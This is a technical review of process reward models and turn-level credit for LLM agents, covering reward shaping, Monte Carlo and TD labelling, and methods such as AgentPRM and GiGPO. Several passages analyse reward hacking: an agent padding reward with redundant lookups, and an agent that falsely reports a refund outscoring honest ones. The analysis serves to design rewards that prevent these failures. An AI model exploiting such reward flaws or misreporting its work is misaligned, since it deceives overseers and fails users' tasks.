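The main experiments used Google's Gemma models on competition mathematics. Beam search with progress scores was over 8% more accurate than sampling whole solutions and choosing with an outcome reward model. For the 9-billion-parameter model, it was also about eight times as compute-efficient as beam search on value alone. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than when it was its own prover. In reinforcement learning, adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7% and needed about a sixth as many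 samples. This comparison shows only that progress is a useful addition to the outcome reward. The evidence that progress is a better training reward than value is the rephrasing failure.

Choudhury tried a similar mixture with an agent, using the progress of a reference policy that succeeded on 65.0% of ALFWorld tasks. Training on the agent's own estimated values was unstable, and success fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Training on the mixture was steadier and reached 82.0% success. But the reference policy's values came from 70,000 rollouts and the agent's own from 10,000, so better data may explain much of the difference.

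### Promise and progress for agents

Xi and colleagues call value "promise" and train their PRM on promise and progress together. The model outputs one number per turn. If $e_t$ is its error at turn $t$, the loss for that turn is, up to constant factors,

$$e_t^2+\beta\,(e_t-e_{t-1})^2$$

A model that predicts every turn's value correctly also gets the differences between turns right, so the progress term does not add a new target. It adds a penalty for errors that change from one turn to the next. The term adds no penalty if a model scores every turn 0.10 too high, but it does if the model scores one turn 0.10 too high and the next 0.10 too low.

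In the largest beam search with the 3-billion-parameter agent, this PRM scored 76.0 on WebShop, while a PRM trained on promise alone scored 54.5. On TextCraft, a crafting game, the scores were 56.7 and 44.3. On BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows instructions, they were nearly equal, at 89.8 and 89.1. The search ranks candidates by the PRM's single output, so the better results must come from more useful value estimates rather than a separate bonus for progress.

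The log-in example that Xi and colleagues use to motivate the method is less convincing. They argue that promise alone fails to capture why leaving the page to log in is important. But value measures the chance of success, not the distance from the target page. Suppose the agent often skips logging in, so its chance of posting the comment is 0.40, and going to the log-in page raises it to 0.70. The correct value after that turn is 0.70, and progress is +0.30. A model that scored distance instead of value might output 0.20, but its progress score would then be −0.20, which is also wrong. The example is a good argument against scoring by distance, but it gives no reason to prefer progress to value.

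A weakness of progress is that a score of 0 can mean either that the turn was useless or that the agent was certain to take it. If the agent always remembers to log in, its chance of success is the same before and after logging in. That turn therefore scores 0, although the task would be impossible without it.

To get progress from a model that only scores turns, Xi and colleagues assume that the value of a state equals the score of the turn that led to it:

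$$V(s_t)=Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The general relationship, with discount factor $\gamma$, is

$$Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})=\mathbb{E}\big[r_{t-1}+\gamma V(s_t)\big]$$

The shortcut equals the advantage if the environment is deterministic, there is no reward before the end, and there is no discounting. Suppose that submitting the refund form works 80% of the time, and otherwise the shop's website crashes and leaves the agent with a 0.50 chance of success. Submitting the form is then worth $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.50=0.90$. If the site crashes and the agent responds with a turn of average quality, that turn's advantage is 0. The shortcut scores the turn 0.50 − 0.90 = −0.40, which penalises the agent for the crash one turn late. Such errors should be common outside simulators.

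### What happens when scores add up

Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards, so scores that look sensible for each turn can add up to the wrong total. The raw values in the refund example sum to 2.80. An agent that found the account, entered the right number and submitted the form would earn only 0.50 + 0.60 + 1 = 2.10, so the redundant lookup and the mistake add 0.70 to the total.

Each further lookup of the account adds about 0.50. An agent that finds the account, looks it up four more times and gives up earns 2.50, which is more than the reward for a clean refund. Adding a separate outcome reward would only increase the number of lookups needed to earn more than a clean refund. Correctness scores have the same flaw, since every harmless turn adds 1.

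Progress scores behave differently. If $s_{T+1}$ is the state after the last turn, with a value equal to the final reward $R$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]=V(s_{T+1})-V(s_1)=R-V(s_1)$$

Every value in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. A successful refund always totals 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 and a failed one totals −0.40, however many idle turns the agent adds.

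The scores cancel only if the negative ones are counted. If a developer kept only the positive scores, the refund with the detour would earn 0.90 and the clean one 0.60. An agent could also earn 0.40 each time it replaced the right order number with the wrong one and corrected it again. Klassen (2016) recalls a real case in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

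Raw values don't cause this problem when the algorithm never adds them together. Choudhury's method trains the agent to choose the response with the highest value in each state, so it encourages an extra lookup only when that is the best available response.

### The shaping theorem

Adding an extra reward to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved when it is safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add to the task's own reward

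$$F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

The best policies for the new reward are then the same as for the old one. The proof is the same cancellation, with discounting:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}F_t=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$$

If the potential is 0 when the task ends, shaping subtracts the same amount, $\Phi(s_1)$, from every attempt that begins at the same starting point, so it cannot favour one policy over another. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without more knowledge of the task, no other form of extra reward based on transitions is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

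Progress in the refund example is a case of this, where the potential is the value of each state and is 0 once the task is over. Turn 5 gets the outcome reward of 1 minus the potential of 0.60, or +0.40, and the other turns get the scores in the table. Klassen points out that the best policy's value function would be an ideal potential because it would make learning easy.

A PRM used as the potential could be badly wrong about every intermediate state and still leave the best policy unchanged, even though errors in a process reward generally train the agent to behave wrongly. But this holds only under the theorem's conditions, which PRMs can easily violate.

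The potential must be 0 at the end of an episode, or at least not depend on what the agent did. Suppose a developer instead uses the PRM's last score as the final potential, and the PRM gives 0.90 to an agent that falsely reports issuing the refund. That agent's total reward is 0 + 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. If the PRM gives a real success 1 and an honest failure 0, an agent that honestly tries gets 1.60 when it succeeds and −0.40 when it fails. At a 40% success rate, it averages 0.40, which is less than the lying agent gets. With the final potential set to 0, lying gets −0.40 and honest attempts average 0.

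Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a learned potential may not meet this condition, so the developer has to impose it. A turn limit makes the problem more likely because it can stop an attempt in a promising state. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves final potentials in place, giving up the guarantee to try to speed up learning.

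The original theorem also assumes a fixed potential. A later extension allows the potential to change if each reward scores the old state with the version current when the agent left it and the new state with the version current when the agent reached it. Recalculating only one of the two scores with a newer PRM breaks the cancellation. Bahrpeyma adds that when the potential depends on the agent's own current policy, as an up-to-date $V^\pi$ does, the guarantee for the original task does not automatically follow. Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, not that the agent will learn faster or ever find it.

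Setlur and colleagues draw on this theorem, but it does not cover their method, because they credit each step only with its own progress, whereas the theorem concerns the sum of all the rewards that follow. With the full sum, the turn with the wrong order number would get +0.50, as it does under PPO with $\lambda = 1$. This is the final reward of 1 minus the 0.50 chance of success before that turn. That chance does not depend on what the agent does in the turn, so its effect on training would average out to zero, and the prover would have no influence on what the agent learns. Using only the turn's own progress, −0.30, gives the prover that influence, but the agent can then learn a bad habit from a consistent error in the prover's scores.

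### Tokens, turns or sub-goals

Progress can be measured over units of any size, because a long unit's progress is the sum of its parts' progress. At the token level, most of the −0.30 for the wrong order number would fall on the few tokens that spell it out. Smaller units locate a mistake more precisely but require more value estimates. They also make each change smaller, so estimation errors can hide it more easily.

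*HISR* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a turn can be too small a unit to score. Opening a fridge and taking out a bowl are two turns in ALFWorld but serve one sub-goal. The method uses GPT-4o to divide each attempt into one segment per sub-goal, and trains a PRM to give the segments scores that add up to the final result. It then adjusts the scores with a hindsight model, which estimates how likely each action was given what happened before and after it. An action gets more weight if the hindsight model gives it a much higher probability than the agent did.

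Lu and colleagues tested the two ideas separately on ALFWorld and VirtualHome, another household simulator:

| Rewards | ALFWorld | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 78.4 | 53.4 |
| Segments | 80.6 | 55.1 |
| Turns, with hindsight weights | 82.1 | 57.9 |
| Segments, with hindsight weights | 83.6 | 59.1 |

Segments helped each time, but by only 1.2 to 2.2 points, and the hindsight weights helped more. The ALFWorld results all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 134, the number of unfamiliar test games that Choudhury reports. If the tests used those 134 games, segments added two or three successes, which could easily be chance.

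Scores that add up to the right total can still be badly distributed. For any single attempt, giving all the credit to the last segment fits the final result as well as an even split does. The PRM favoured later segments, which received 66.3% of its reward. In a task to clean a bowl and put it in the fridge, fetching the bowl earned 0.118, cleaning it 0.132 and putting it away 0.681. The hindsight weights changed these to 0.205, 0.167 and 0.589.

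Larger units can also hide mistakes. GPT-4o often put several failed tries at one sub-goal into the same segment. If turns 3 and 4 of the refund formed a segment called "enter the order number", its progress would be −0.30 + 0.40 = +0.10, the same as if the agent had entered the right number the first time. The total is fair, but it doesn't show the agent which turn to avoid.

The best unit also depends on the environment. More than half of the ALFWorld segments contained at least two turns. In WebShop, GPT-4o judged that 89.3% of the attempts needed no grouping, and Lu and colleagues went back to scoring individual turns.

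## How are turn values estimated by sampling, and what does it cost?

The refund example assumed that the exact chance of success was known before and after every turn. In practice, a developer has to estimate it. The most direct way, called Monte Carlo labelling, is to run the agent repeatedly from a given point to the end of the task and count how often it succeeds. Accurate estimates take many of these rollouts, and each has to start from the same situation.

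### Counting successes

To label turn 3 of the refund, the developer stops the agent just after it enters the wrong order number and runs K rollouts from there. If $R_k$ is 1 when rollout $k$ ends in the right refund and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate is

$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

If 3 of 16 rollouts succeed, the label is 0.19, close to the true value of 0.20. A PRM can learn to predict these labels from the text, so nobody has to run rollouts once the agent is in use.

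If the environment behaves randomly, the estimate depends on where the rollouts start. Rollouts that begin after the environment's reply estimate the value of the state the agent happened to reach. To estimate the value of the action, the developer has to repeat it in every rollout. In the earlier example of a refund form that sometimes crashes the website, submitting the form would score either 1 or 0.50 if the rollouts began after the website's reply, and 0.90 on average if every rollout repeated the submission.

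For a true chance of success $p$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

At $p = 0.5$ and K = 16, the standard error is 0.125. Progress is the difference between two estimates, and if both are independent and near 0.5, its standard error is about 0.18, which is larger than many effects a developer would want to detect. Finding the customer's account raised the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.50, but with 16 rollouts before and after, the estimated progress would be negative about 23% of the time and exactly 0 another 12%. The wrong order number is easier to catch, because with a drop from 0.50 to 0.20, the estimated progress would be negative about 95% of the time.

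Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts. Reducing the standard error of a difference to 0.05 takes about 200 rollouts at each point, the same number of tries per action needed to distinguish 0.50 from 0.40 using final results alone. Sampling takes just as many tries for a given precision, but it lets the developer choose where to use them.

Errors in neighbouring turns are also linked, because the estimate after one turn usually serves as the estimate before the next. Suppose 10 of 16 rollouts succeed after the second account lookup, giving an estimate of 0.625 when the true value is 0.50, and the other estimates are exact. The useless lookup then appears to raise the value by 0.125, and the wrong order number appears to lower it by 0.425 instead of 0.30.

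Training a PRM removes some of this noise. If the PRM cannot distinguish two turns, its best prediction for both is the average of their labels. It may therefore learn as much about a mistake from a hundred different wrong-number turns with one rollout each as from one such turn with a hundred rollouts, and the different turns cover more situations. Systematic errors in the labels do not average out.

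Sampling is least informative on very hard tasks. An agent with a 2% chance of success fails all 16 rollouts 72% of the time. If a good action doubles that chance to 4%, the agent still fails all 16 rollouts 52% of the time. Most labels are therefore 0 for both good and bad turns. Final rewards on these tasks are already too rare to learn from.

### One success or the share of successes

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, distinguish two ways of turning rollouts into labels. The soft label is the share that succeed, as above. The hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if none does. Math-Shepherd's labels were hard ones. The chance that a turn gets a hard label of 1 is

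$$1-(1-p)^K$$

so a turn with a true chance of 0.10 counts as good with probability $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81%.

| True chance of success | Counts as good, 8 rollouts | Counts as good, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.20 | 83% | 97% |
| 0.50 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

This is the same formula as for an agent that gets K tries and a perfect checker. More rollouts make a soft label more precise but a hard label more lenient. With 16 rollouts, the wrong order number would almost always count as a good turn.

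Hard labels can make sense in mathematics, where the developer usually wants to know whether the reasoning so far is correct. If a model can still reach the right answer from a given step, the reasoning up to that step may contain no serious error. But an agent can sometimes recover from almost any mistake, so a hard label of 0 mostly marks turns that made the task impossible to complete.

A large visual-reasoning dataset shows how lenient the rule is. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.17 million steps with 16 continuations each. On average 14% of the continuations failed, yet only 3.57% of the steps were labelled "wrong". Many steps with just one or two successes were labelled correct, and Li and colleagues argue that these act like flipped labels. They trained PRMs on different quarters of the data. The best quarter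 was chosen to favour solutions with both correct and incorrect steps. It gave better results than a quarter with about as many incorrect steps but lower success rates, which suggests that doubtful positive labels did harm. Training on a tenth of the data, chosen for mixed solutions with reliable positive labels, matched training on the full dataset.

### What the rollouts cost

Suppose a trajectory has $T$ turns and each rollout runs to the same total length. Labelling every turn with K rollouts takes

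$$K\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t)=\frac{K\,T(T-1)}{2}$$

further turns. For 20 turns and 16 rollouts, that is 3,040 turns to label one trajectory, enough to pay for 152 complete new attempts. The cost grows with the square of the length. At the 64 turns and 131,000 tokens of the software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, the same labelling would take about 32,000 turns, or 66 million tokens if the turns were of average length.

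A developer can save rollouts by labelling only some of the turns. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) labels a mathematical solution from the beginning and stops at the first step from which none of eight rollouts succeeds. It runs no rollouts on solutions with the right answer to questions the model usually solves, and treats all their steps as correct. This produced 197,000 labelled solutions in 374.5 GPU-hours. The stopping rule suits a search for the first mistake but is risky for an agent. After the wrong order number, all eight rollouts would fail 17% of the time, and labelling would stop just before the turn that corrects the mistake.

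Tree search can also decide where to sample, by concentrating rollouts on promising branches. Choudhury rejected it in favour of plain sampling, as did Ding and colleagues, because each choice in the search depends on earlier results, which makes it hard to run in parallel. Temporal-difference estimates rely partly on the model's own predictions, which avoids the extra rollouts and therefore most of the token use.

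Sampling can also take less compute if rollouts share their early turns. *Tree-GRPO*, the method in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, branches from common prefixes to get more rollouts out of a fixed budget of tokens or tool calls. For example, eight separate attempts of 20 turns take 160 turns, but eight that share their first ten turns take only 90. However, the eight attempts are less varied because they all start with the same ten turns.

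### Returning to the same point

In mathematics, a developer can return to an earlier point by giving the model the problem and the steps completed up to that point. Zhang distinguishes this from two stronger operations: resuming the exact internal state of the text generation and restoring a saved copy of the environment. Giving the model the earlier text does neither, so a transcript of the first three turns of the refund doesn't put the wrong order number back into the form.

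Zhang proves that when records omit part of the situation, it may be impossible to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a shop has two equally common types of account and a refund form for each, A and B. Staff can see the account type and always use the matching form, and every refund succeeds, but the records don't include the type. Form A might work for every account and form B only for its own type, or the reverse. Form A's average success rate would be 0.50 higher than form B's in the first case and 0.50 lower in the second, but the records would be identical. To find out which is true, someone has to restore an account to its earlier state and try the other form.

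If the developer can do that, and both branches continue under the same rules, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the choice's effect. Even then, Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much the results vary when the choice stays the same. Of the 42 papers the survey audited in detail, 19 had some way to handle limited replay.

Restoring the state is easy in a simulated shop, because the developer can copy the shop's database before each rollout. The developer can also repeat the recorded actions from the start, if the same actions always get the same replies. On a live website, neither may be possible. Sixteen rollouts from just before the last turn of the refund could send the customer sixteen refunds. Even harmless rollouts may start from different states, because prices, stock and page layouts change over time.

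Irreversible actions are a problem for sampling only outside a simulator. In Sokoban, the developer can restore the board after a box gets stuck, and rollouts from the stuck position will correctly show that the chance of success is 0. When actions spend real money or delete real files, the turns that most need accurate labels are also the most harmful to repeat. Sampling in a copy of the shop, with simulated customers, avoids this danger, but the labels then estimate the chance of success in the copy, which may differ from the chance in the real shop.

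### Choudhury's AgentPRM

Choudhury's AgentPRM gets repeated samples without saving the environment. The agent makes several complete attempts at each task from the beginning, and the method afterwards looks for points that more than one attempt passed through. Training repeats three stages:

1. **Collect and label.** The current agent attempts tasks in many parallel copies of the environment. A hash table, which finds exact matches quickly, stores each pair of a state and an action together with the set $G(s,a)$ of trajectories that contain it. The label is the average of their later rewards, with discounting, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

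$$\hat Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau\in G(s,a)}\ \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$$

2. **Train the PRM.** The PRM, $Q_\phi$, learns the labels by minimising the cross-entropy $-\hat Q\log Q_\phi-(1-\hat Q)\log(1-Q_\phi)$, which is lowest on average when the PRM predicts the mean label.

3. **Train the agent.** Starting from stored states, the agent writes alternative responses, the PRM ranks them, and an online version of DPO makes the better ones more likely. The new agent $\pi_i$ maximises

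$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_\phi(s,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_{i-1}\big)$$

where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the previous agent. Choudhury uses the previous agent here instead of the original one because the PRM has only learned from the previous agent's rollouts.

The third stage works on single responses to stored states, so it does not need to interact with the environment and can use standard software for training language models on feedback.

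Many labels probably rest on a single rollout, because two attempts share a state only if their whole histories match. If two attempts have a 70% chance of taking the same action at each turn, only about 3% of pairs will still match after ten turns. The shortage of data in Choudhury's ranking experiment also suggests that shared states are rare. Most of the averaging must therefore happen inside the PRM, across similar turns.

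The agent and the PRM were both 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and the agent had first learned by imitation. These are its success rates on unfamiliar ALFWorld games:

| Agent | On its own | With best-of-16 in each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Before AgentPRM | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

Across 134 games, the first two rounds added 28 successes, which is hard to attribute to luck, but the third added only three. The final agent outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, which succeeded in 76.1% of games with the same prompt but without training on them. The paper lacks a more useful comparison with an agent trained on outcome rewards alone, using the same number of attempts. The results therefore show that the loop improves the agent, but not how much of the improvement comes from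 scoring turns.

The number of rollouts used is also unclear. The description of the experiment gives 10,000 per round, but a later comparison lists 70,000 for the same success rates. At about 15 actions per rollout, that is about 150,000 or 1 million turns per round.

In the first round, performance took over 500 training steps to start rising quickly. Choudhury found two ways to speed up learning without changing the PRM. Success peaked at 82% instead of 73.9% when half of the stored states came from a stronger agent's attempts, and at 84% when the prompt told the agent to try different strategies. So the first round was held back partly by which states and responses the PRM scored, and better value estimates alone would not have fixed that.

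Expert demonstrations can replace some of the rollouts. A variant called InversePRM learns to distinguish an expert agent's turns from those of the agent in training, without using outcome rewards. With 10,000 demonstrations, the trained agent succeeded in 82.8% of games after one round and 86.6% after two, compared with 63.4% from imitating the same demonstrations directly. This method reduces exploration but requires an expert, which here already succeeded in 91.0% of games.

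### Too few rollouts, and a repair

Choudhury blames the unstable run that fell from 64% to 32% on noise in the PRM, which had only 10,000 rollouts to learn from. The noisy scores made the agent unlearn good behaviour it had picked up by imitation. (A PRM trained on this amount of data also became open to reward hacking, a subject for a later section.)

The repair, mixing in the progress of a reference policy $\mu$, changed the PRM's labels to

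$$(1-\alpha)\,\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a), \qquad A^\mu(s,a)=r+\gamma V^\mu(s')-V^\mu(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state after the turn. At $\alpha=0$ these are the original labels, and at $\alpha=1$ the method becomes a form of imitation learning. The steadier run, which reached 82.0%, used $\alpha=0.5$.

This may have helped by reducing sampling noise. Halving the weight on the agent's own estimates halves the noise they contribute. The reference policy's values were estimated from seven times as many rollouts, which cuts their sampling error by a factor of about 2.6, other things being equal. But the fix requires many extra rollouts unless the reference rollouts already exist. A developer who had to collect them could instead put the same resources into more rollouts from the agent itself, and the experiment doesn't show which would work better.

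### Reusing states that several attempts reach

GRPO already runs a group of attempts at the same task, and these attempts often pass through the same states. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these shared states to assign credit to individual turns. Its method, GiGPO, does this without training a PRM or critic or running extra rollouts.

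GiGPO first gives every attempt an advantage $A^E$ for its final reward, as GRPO does. It then collects all the actions that any attempt took in the same state $s$ and computes each one's discounted later reward, $R_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$. An action's step advantage $A^S$ is the difference between its $R_t$ and the average for that state, which one version of the method also divides by the standard deviation. The total credit is

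$$A(a_t)=A^E(\tau)+\omega A^S(a_t)$$

with $\omega=1$ and $\gamma=0.95$ in the experiments.

Suppose two attempts at the refund reach an empty refund form. In the first, the agent enters the wrong number, clears the form, enters the right number and submits it. In the second, it leaves the form and fails. The state "empty form" now has three actions to compare:

| Action at the empty form | Discounted later reward | Step advantage |
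|---|---|---|
| Enters the right number | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Enters the wrong number | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Leaves the form | 0 | −0.60 |

GiGPO ranks the right number above the wrong one, whereas GRPO gives both the same credit. GiGPO does so only because discounting favours the action closer to the reward. The wrong number still gets positive credit because this attempt happened to recover from it. Each action's value is a Monte Carlo estimate from a single rollout, so averaging out the luck takes many updates.

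Feng and colleagues trained agents with groups of eight attempts and averaged the success rates over three runs:

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, with standard deviation | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, without | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |

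This is good evidence for turn-level credit, because the methods used the same training settings and final reward. Removing either the attempt-level or the step-level part made the results clearly worse. The grouping and extra arithmetic added 0.54 seconds to each training iteration, which otherwise took about 363 seconds. That is an increase of 0.15%, not the "less than 0.002%" that the paper gives.

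How well the method works depends on how often states repeat. In ALFWorld, over 65% of states occurred more than once within a group throughout training. Early on, more than a fifth occurred at least ten times, largely because the untrained agent kept returning to the same states. By the end, most groups contained six to eight actions, since all eight attempts were following much the same route. The comparison may then provide little information, because if every action in a group is the same, there is no way to tell whether another would be better.

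If no state repeats, $A^S$ is 0 and GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that identical states may be hard to find in complex environments. On a live website, a changed advertisement or timestamp could prevent a match, and an agent that writes code may never produce the same files twice. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states, but leave this for future work. Looser matching risks grouping situations that only look alike, such as an empty refund form before and after the agent has sent the money.

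A later method, *GAGPO* (2026), kept GiGPO's training settings and changed only how it assigns credit. Over the first 120 training steps on ALFWorld, its step advantages varied less than GiGPO's and had fewer extreme values. This made training smoother, but advantages that vary less aren't necessarily more accurate.

### When the model completing the rollouts distorts the labels

More rollouts reduce random error, but they don't remove bias from the model that produces them. The best evidence on this bias comes from mathematics, where researchers can compare labels with human judgements of each step.

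Ding and colleagues tested several models on 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error. Each model ran eight rollouts from every step. Weak models often fail from a correct step, which makes the label place the error too early, while strong models often repair a mistake and reach the right answer, so the label places the error too late or misses it. The noise rate was 56.2% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 51.8% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model.

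The SCAN method reduces this noise by first measuring how often the model solves each question from scratch. It keeps mainly questions with a high solve rate and divides each step's success rate by the question's solve rate, capping the result at 1. For example, if the model solves a question 80% of the time and succeeds in 60% of rollouts from some step, the step scores 0.75. SCAN uses these soft scores only for the two steps before the first apparent error and hard labels elsewhere, because using soft labels throughout made the PRM worse. The noise rates fell to 19.1% and 29.4%, although part of the fall must come from leaving out difficult questions.

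SCAN trained a PRM on labels from a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, using about 6% of the usual sampling computation. The PRM located errors about as well as one trained on human labels, with F1 scores, which combine accuracy on correct and faulty solutions, of 56.8 and 56.5 respectively. The benefit was smaller for choosing answers, where the best SCAN model averaged 70.1% when picking one of eight solutions and a simple majority vote scored 68.7%.

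To reduce the same noise, Xie and colleagues instead use a language model to check whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly corrects the step being evaluated. If so, they count the rollout as a failure for that step. When the Qwen mathematics model completed the rollouts, this raised agreement with human labels from 66.5% to 69.3%. They then train the PRM in several rounds, replacing labels with the PRM's own predictions where the two differ strongly.

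| Training labels | F1 for finding errors | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing self-corrections | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After also revising labels in training | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The second stage rests on the assumption that strong disagreement usually means the label is wrong. This is bold when about 31% of the labels still conflict with human judgement, but the results improved in every round. The practical gain is modest, because a majority vote already scored 75.8%. However, a PRM trained on the ordinary hard labels chose worse answers than the model gave without any selection, at 72.7%. Neither study used its PRM for reinforcement learning.

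Whether any of this counts as noise for an agent depends on what the score should measure. Xie and colleagues want it to measure whether the turn is correct. If it should measure the agent's own chance of success, the label should include recovery from mistakes. Their filter would discard every rollout in which the refund agent noticed the wrong order number, and the turn's score would fall from 0.20 to about 0. The lower score would correctly mark the turn as a mistake but underestimate the agent's chance of success.

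Value labels are distorted when a model other than the agent in training completes the rollouts. A more careful agent might recover from the wrong order number 45% of the time, so its rollouts would make the mistake look less than half as harmful as it is for the agent in training, assuming both had a 0.50 chance of success beforehand. Choudhury's loop avoids this by collecting new rollouts from the current agent in each round, but it has to repeat the sampling every time the agent improves.

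## Can a model supply turn rewards without extra rollouts?

A learned model can score turns using the complete attempts the agent already makes, expert demonstrations, or a known answer, without rerunning the agent from every intermediate point. But the scores inherit the model's errors, which more data of the same kind may not remove. Several such methods have trained better agents than final rewards alone did, although some of the published margins are smaller than they look.

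Researchers sometimes call these rewards model-based because a learned model predicts them, though elsewhere in reinforcement learning the term usually means planning with a simulated world. Whether a learned model removes the need for rollouts depends on where its training labels come from. Many PRMs, including Choudhury's, learn from Monte Carlo labels, which come from rollouts.

### Learning from later predictions

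A temporal-difference (TD) estimate uses the PRM's own scores for later turns as part of the label for an earlier one. Suppose the PRM gives the wrong order number a score of 0.20 and the corrected form one turn later a score of 0.60. If the agent almost always makes that correction, 0.20 is too low, and the PRM can learn this from the later score without anyone finishing the attempts.

Xi and colleagues train their AgentPRM with a version called generalised advantage estimation, the same weighted sum of prediction errors that PPO uses. Write $M_t$ for the PRM's score for turn $t$. Without discounting or rewards before the end, the prediction error is $\delta_t = M_t - M_{t-1}$, and at the last turn the final reward $R$ takes the place of $M_T$. (The paper's formula, read literally, adds the two at the last turn, which can't be the intention.) The label for a turn is

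$$\hat Q_t = M_{t-1} + \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Collecting the terms gives a weighted average of the PRM's scores and the final reward:

$$\hat Q_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^k M_{t+k} + \lambda^{T-t}R$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the label is the final reward, which is a Monte Carlo label from a single rollout. At $\lambda = 0$, it is the score the PRM already gives, so the PRM would learn only about last turns. Xi and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.95$.

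That is close to the Monte Carlo end, and the labels are noisy. Even if the PRM scored every turn of the refund correctly, the turn with the wrong order number would get a label of 0.94 instead of 0.20, because this attempt happened to recover. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the label would be 0.50. At either setting, the average label over many attempts is correct as long as the PRM's scores are correct.

Any errors in the PRM's scores go back into the labels, because those scores make up $1-\lambda^{T-t}$ of each label. In WebShop, where Xi and colleagues allow six turns, that share is 23% for the first turn of a full-length attempt. In BabyAI and TextCraft, which allow up to 20 turns, it is 62%, so the labels for early turns of long tasks depend mostly on the PRM's own scores. Zhang describes $\lambda$ as a trade-off between bias and variance, so a developer can't minimise both.

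### How strong is the evidence against Monte Carlo labels?

Xi and colleagues compared the two kinds of label directly. A 3-billion-parameter agent made 16 complete attempts at each training task for TD estimation, and one attempt followed by 16 rollouts from each turn for Monte Carlo labelling. The results below are for the largest beam search and for best-of-64. Scores for WebShop and the mathematics problems are percentages of success, and those for BabyAI are its own reward on a similar scale.

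| Task | Tokens for Monte Carlo, relative to TD | Beam search: Monte Carlo | Beam search: TD | Best-of-64: Monte Carlo | Best-of-64: TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1.9 | 70.5 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| BabyAI | 2.8 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| Mathematics | 1.5 | 70.1 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 74.7 |

The token saving is believable and should grow with task length. For a task with $T$ turns, Monte Carlo labelling generates $T + 16T(T-1)/2$ turns and TD estimation generates $16T$, so Monte Carlo labelling generates about $(T-1)/2$ times as many. The agent ratios in the table fit attempts of roughly five to seven turns. The ratio would be nearly 10 at 20 turns and about 32 at 64 turns.

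The evidence that TD labels are also better is weaker. The Monte Carlo baseline used hard labels, which are very lenient with 16 rollouts. A fairer baseline would have used the share of successful rollouts, which needs no extra rollouts. The Monte Carlo PRM was also trained on labelled turns from only one attempt per task, while the TD-trained PRM used turns from 16 attempts, which covered a wider range of situations.

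The agent tests were small too, with 100 tasks in WebShop and 90 in BabyAI. If the two WebShop results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 6 points, which is larger than the 5.5-point gap between them in beam search. TD estimation did better in every setting the paper lists, but those settings reuse the same PRMs and tasks. Hard Monte Carlo labels were still useful, as the PRM trained on them scored 70.5 in the WebShop beam search, compared with 54.5 for a PRM trained on promise alone.

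Xi and colleagues also say that their method is more than eight times as compute-efficient as other reward models. This figure comes from best-of-N sampling, where the other models needed on average about eight times as many sampled attempts to match AgentPRM's results. It does not measure the compute used for labelling. The average includes TextCraft, which has 97 test tasks and was not part of the comparison with Monte Carlo labels.

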